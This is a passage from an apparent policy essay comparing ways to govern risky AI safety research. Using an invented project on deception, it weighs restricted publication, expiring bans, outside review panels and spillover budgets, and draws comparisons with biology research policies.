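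The team could also do the research and limit who learns about it. It might give the full method to a few safety groups that promise not to pass it on, and publish only its findings about deception. Suppose this preserves 70 per cent of the benefit and cuts the chance of a spillover from 20 to 5 per cent. The project then comes out 7 − 3 − 3 = 1 better than the alternative, whereas with full publication it would come out 5 worse. The 2026 pathogen policy similarly lets researchers include publication choices among the safeguards in their plans.

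Secrecy works less well if the team belongs to a company that trains frontier models, because the engineers best placed to use the method are then colleagues. A saving that only one company has also gives that company more reason to race. The company would therefore have to keep the method from its own training staff. It could do this, but it would give up a cheaper training run after paying for the research that made it possible.

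The last design is a rule that expires unless somebody renews it. A field could ban projects that might improve training efficiency for six months and require new reasons for each extension. If engineers elsewhere discover the same saving during the ban, the method no longer has a spillover and the team can begin. The project would still deliver about 6.7 of its 10 units of benefit if it started after six months, but only 3.3 if it started after a year, so the term has to be short.

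Requiring officials to review a ban is different from giving it an expiry date, because the ban continues if they neglect the review. The 2026 pathogen policy, for example, requires a review at least every four years but sets no expiry date. The suspensions of 2014 and 2025 both lasted until the government had written a new policy, and the people waiting for their grants could do little to hurry it. Permission can also be made to expire. Under a draft NIH biosafety policy (2026), an institution would need NIH to approve its written assurance of compliance, and the approval would last four years. Research would then stop if officials were slow to renew the approval, whereas an expiring ban would let it resume.

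### How the procedures compare

The ratings below are judgements based on the invented project and what happened in biology. "Loss of good research" means how much worthwhile work the procedure is likely to prevent or delay.

| Procedure | Noise | Bias | Competitive pressure | Loss of good research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | Low | Moderate, through definitions and choice of tests | Moderate | High |
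| Free judgement | High | High | High | Low |
| Raised bar | Moderate | Moderate, or high if teams adjust their estimates to pass | High | Moderate |
| Default ban with outside exceptions | Moderate | Low for projects the panel sees, high for the rest | Low if the panel controls funding, otherwise high | Moderate, or high if reviews are slow |
| Spillover budget | Moderate | Low for benefits, high for spillovers | Moderate | Low to moderate |
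| Restricted publication | Moderate | Moderate | Low among outsiders, high inside a company | Low |
| Expiring ban | Low until renewal | Moderate until renewal, then high | High at renewal | High at first, then lower if the ban lapses |

Under a budget, errors in the projects' estimated spillover partly cancel in the total. If 25 projects each have an independent error of typically 4 days, the total is typically off by 20 days, rather than the 100 it would be if every error ran in the same direction. The errors cancel less if the teams share a mistaken theory about what speeds up AI.

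The raised bar is more vulnerable to competition than it looks. A company can lower the margin a little each time a rival gets ahead, and no single reduction looks like breaking a promise. An outside panel makes these reductions harder to hide, but only if the company can't replace the panel or stop referring projects to it.

Some of the designs can also make up for each other's weaknesses. In the example, outside review made the largest difference by changing how the team did the research, and restricted publication kept most of the benefit while lowering the risk. A panel could require both by approving work on finished models on the condition that the full method goes only to named safety groups. The team would then have an answer within three months if the panel already existed when the team applied.
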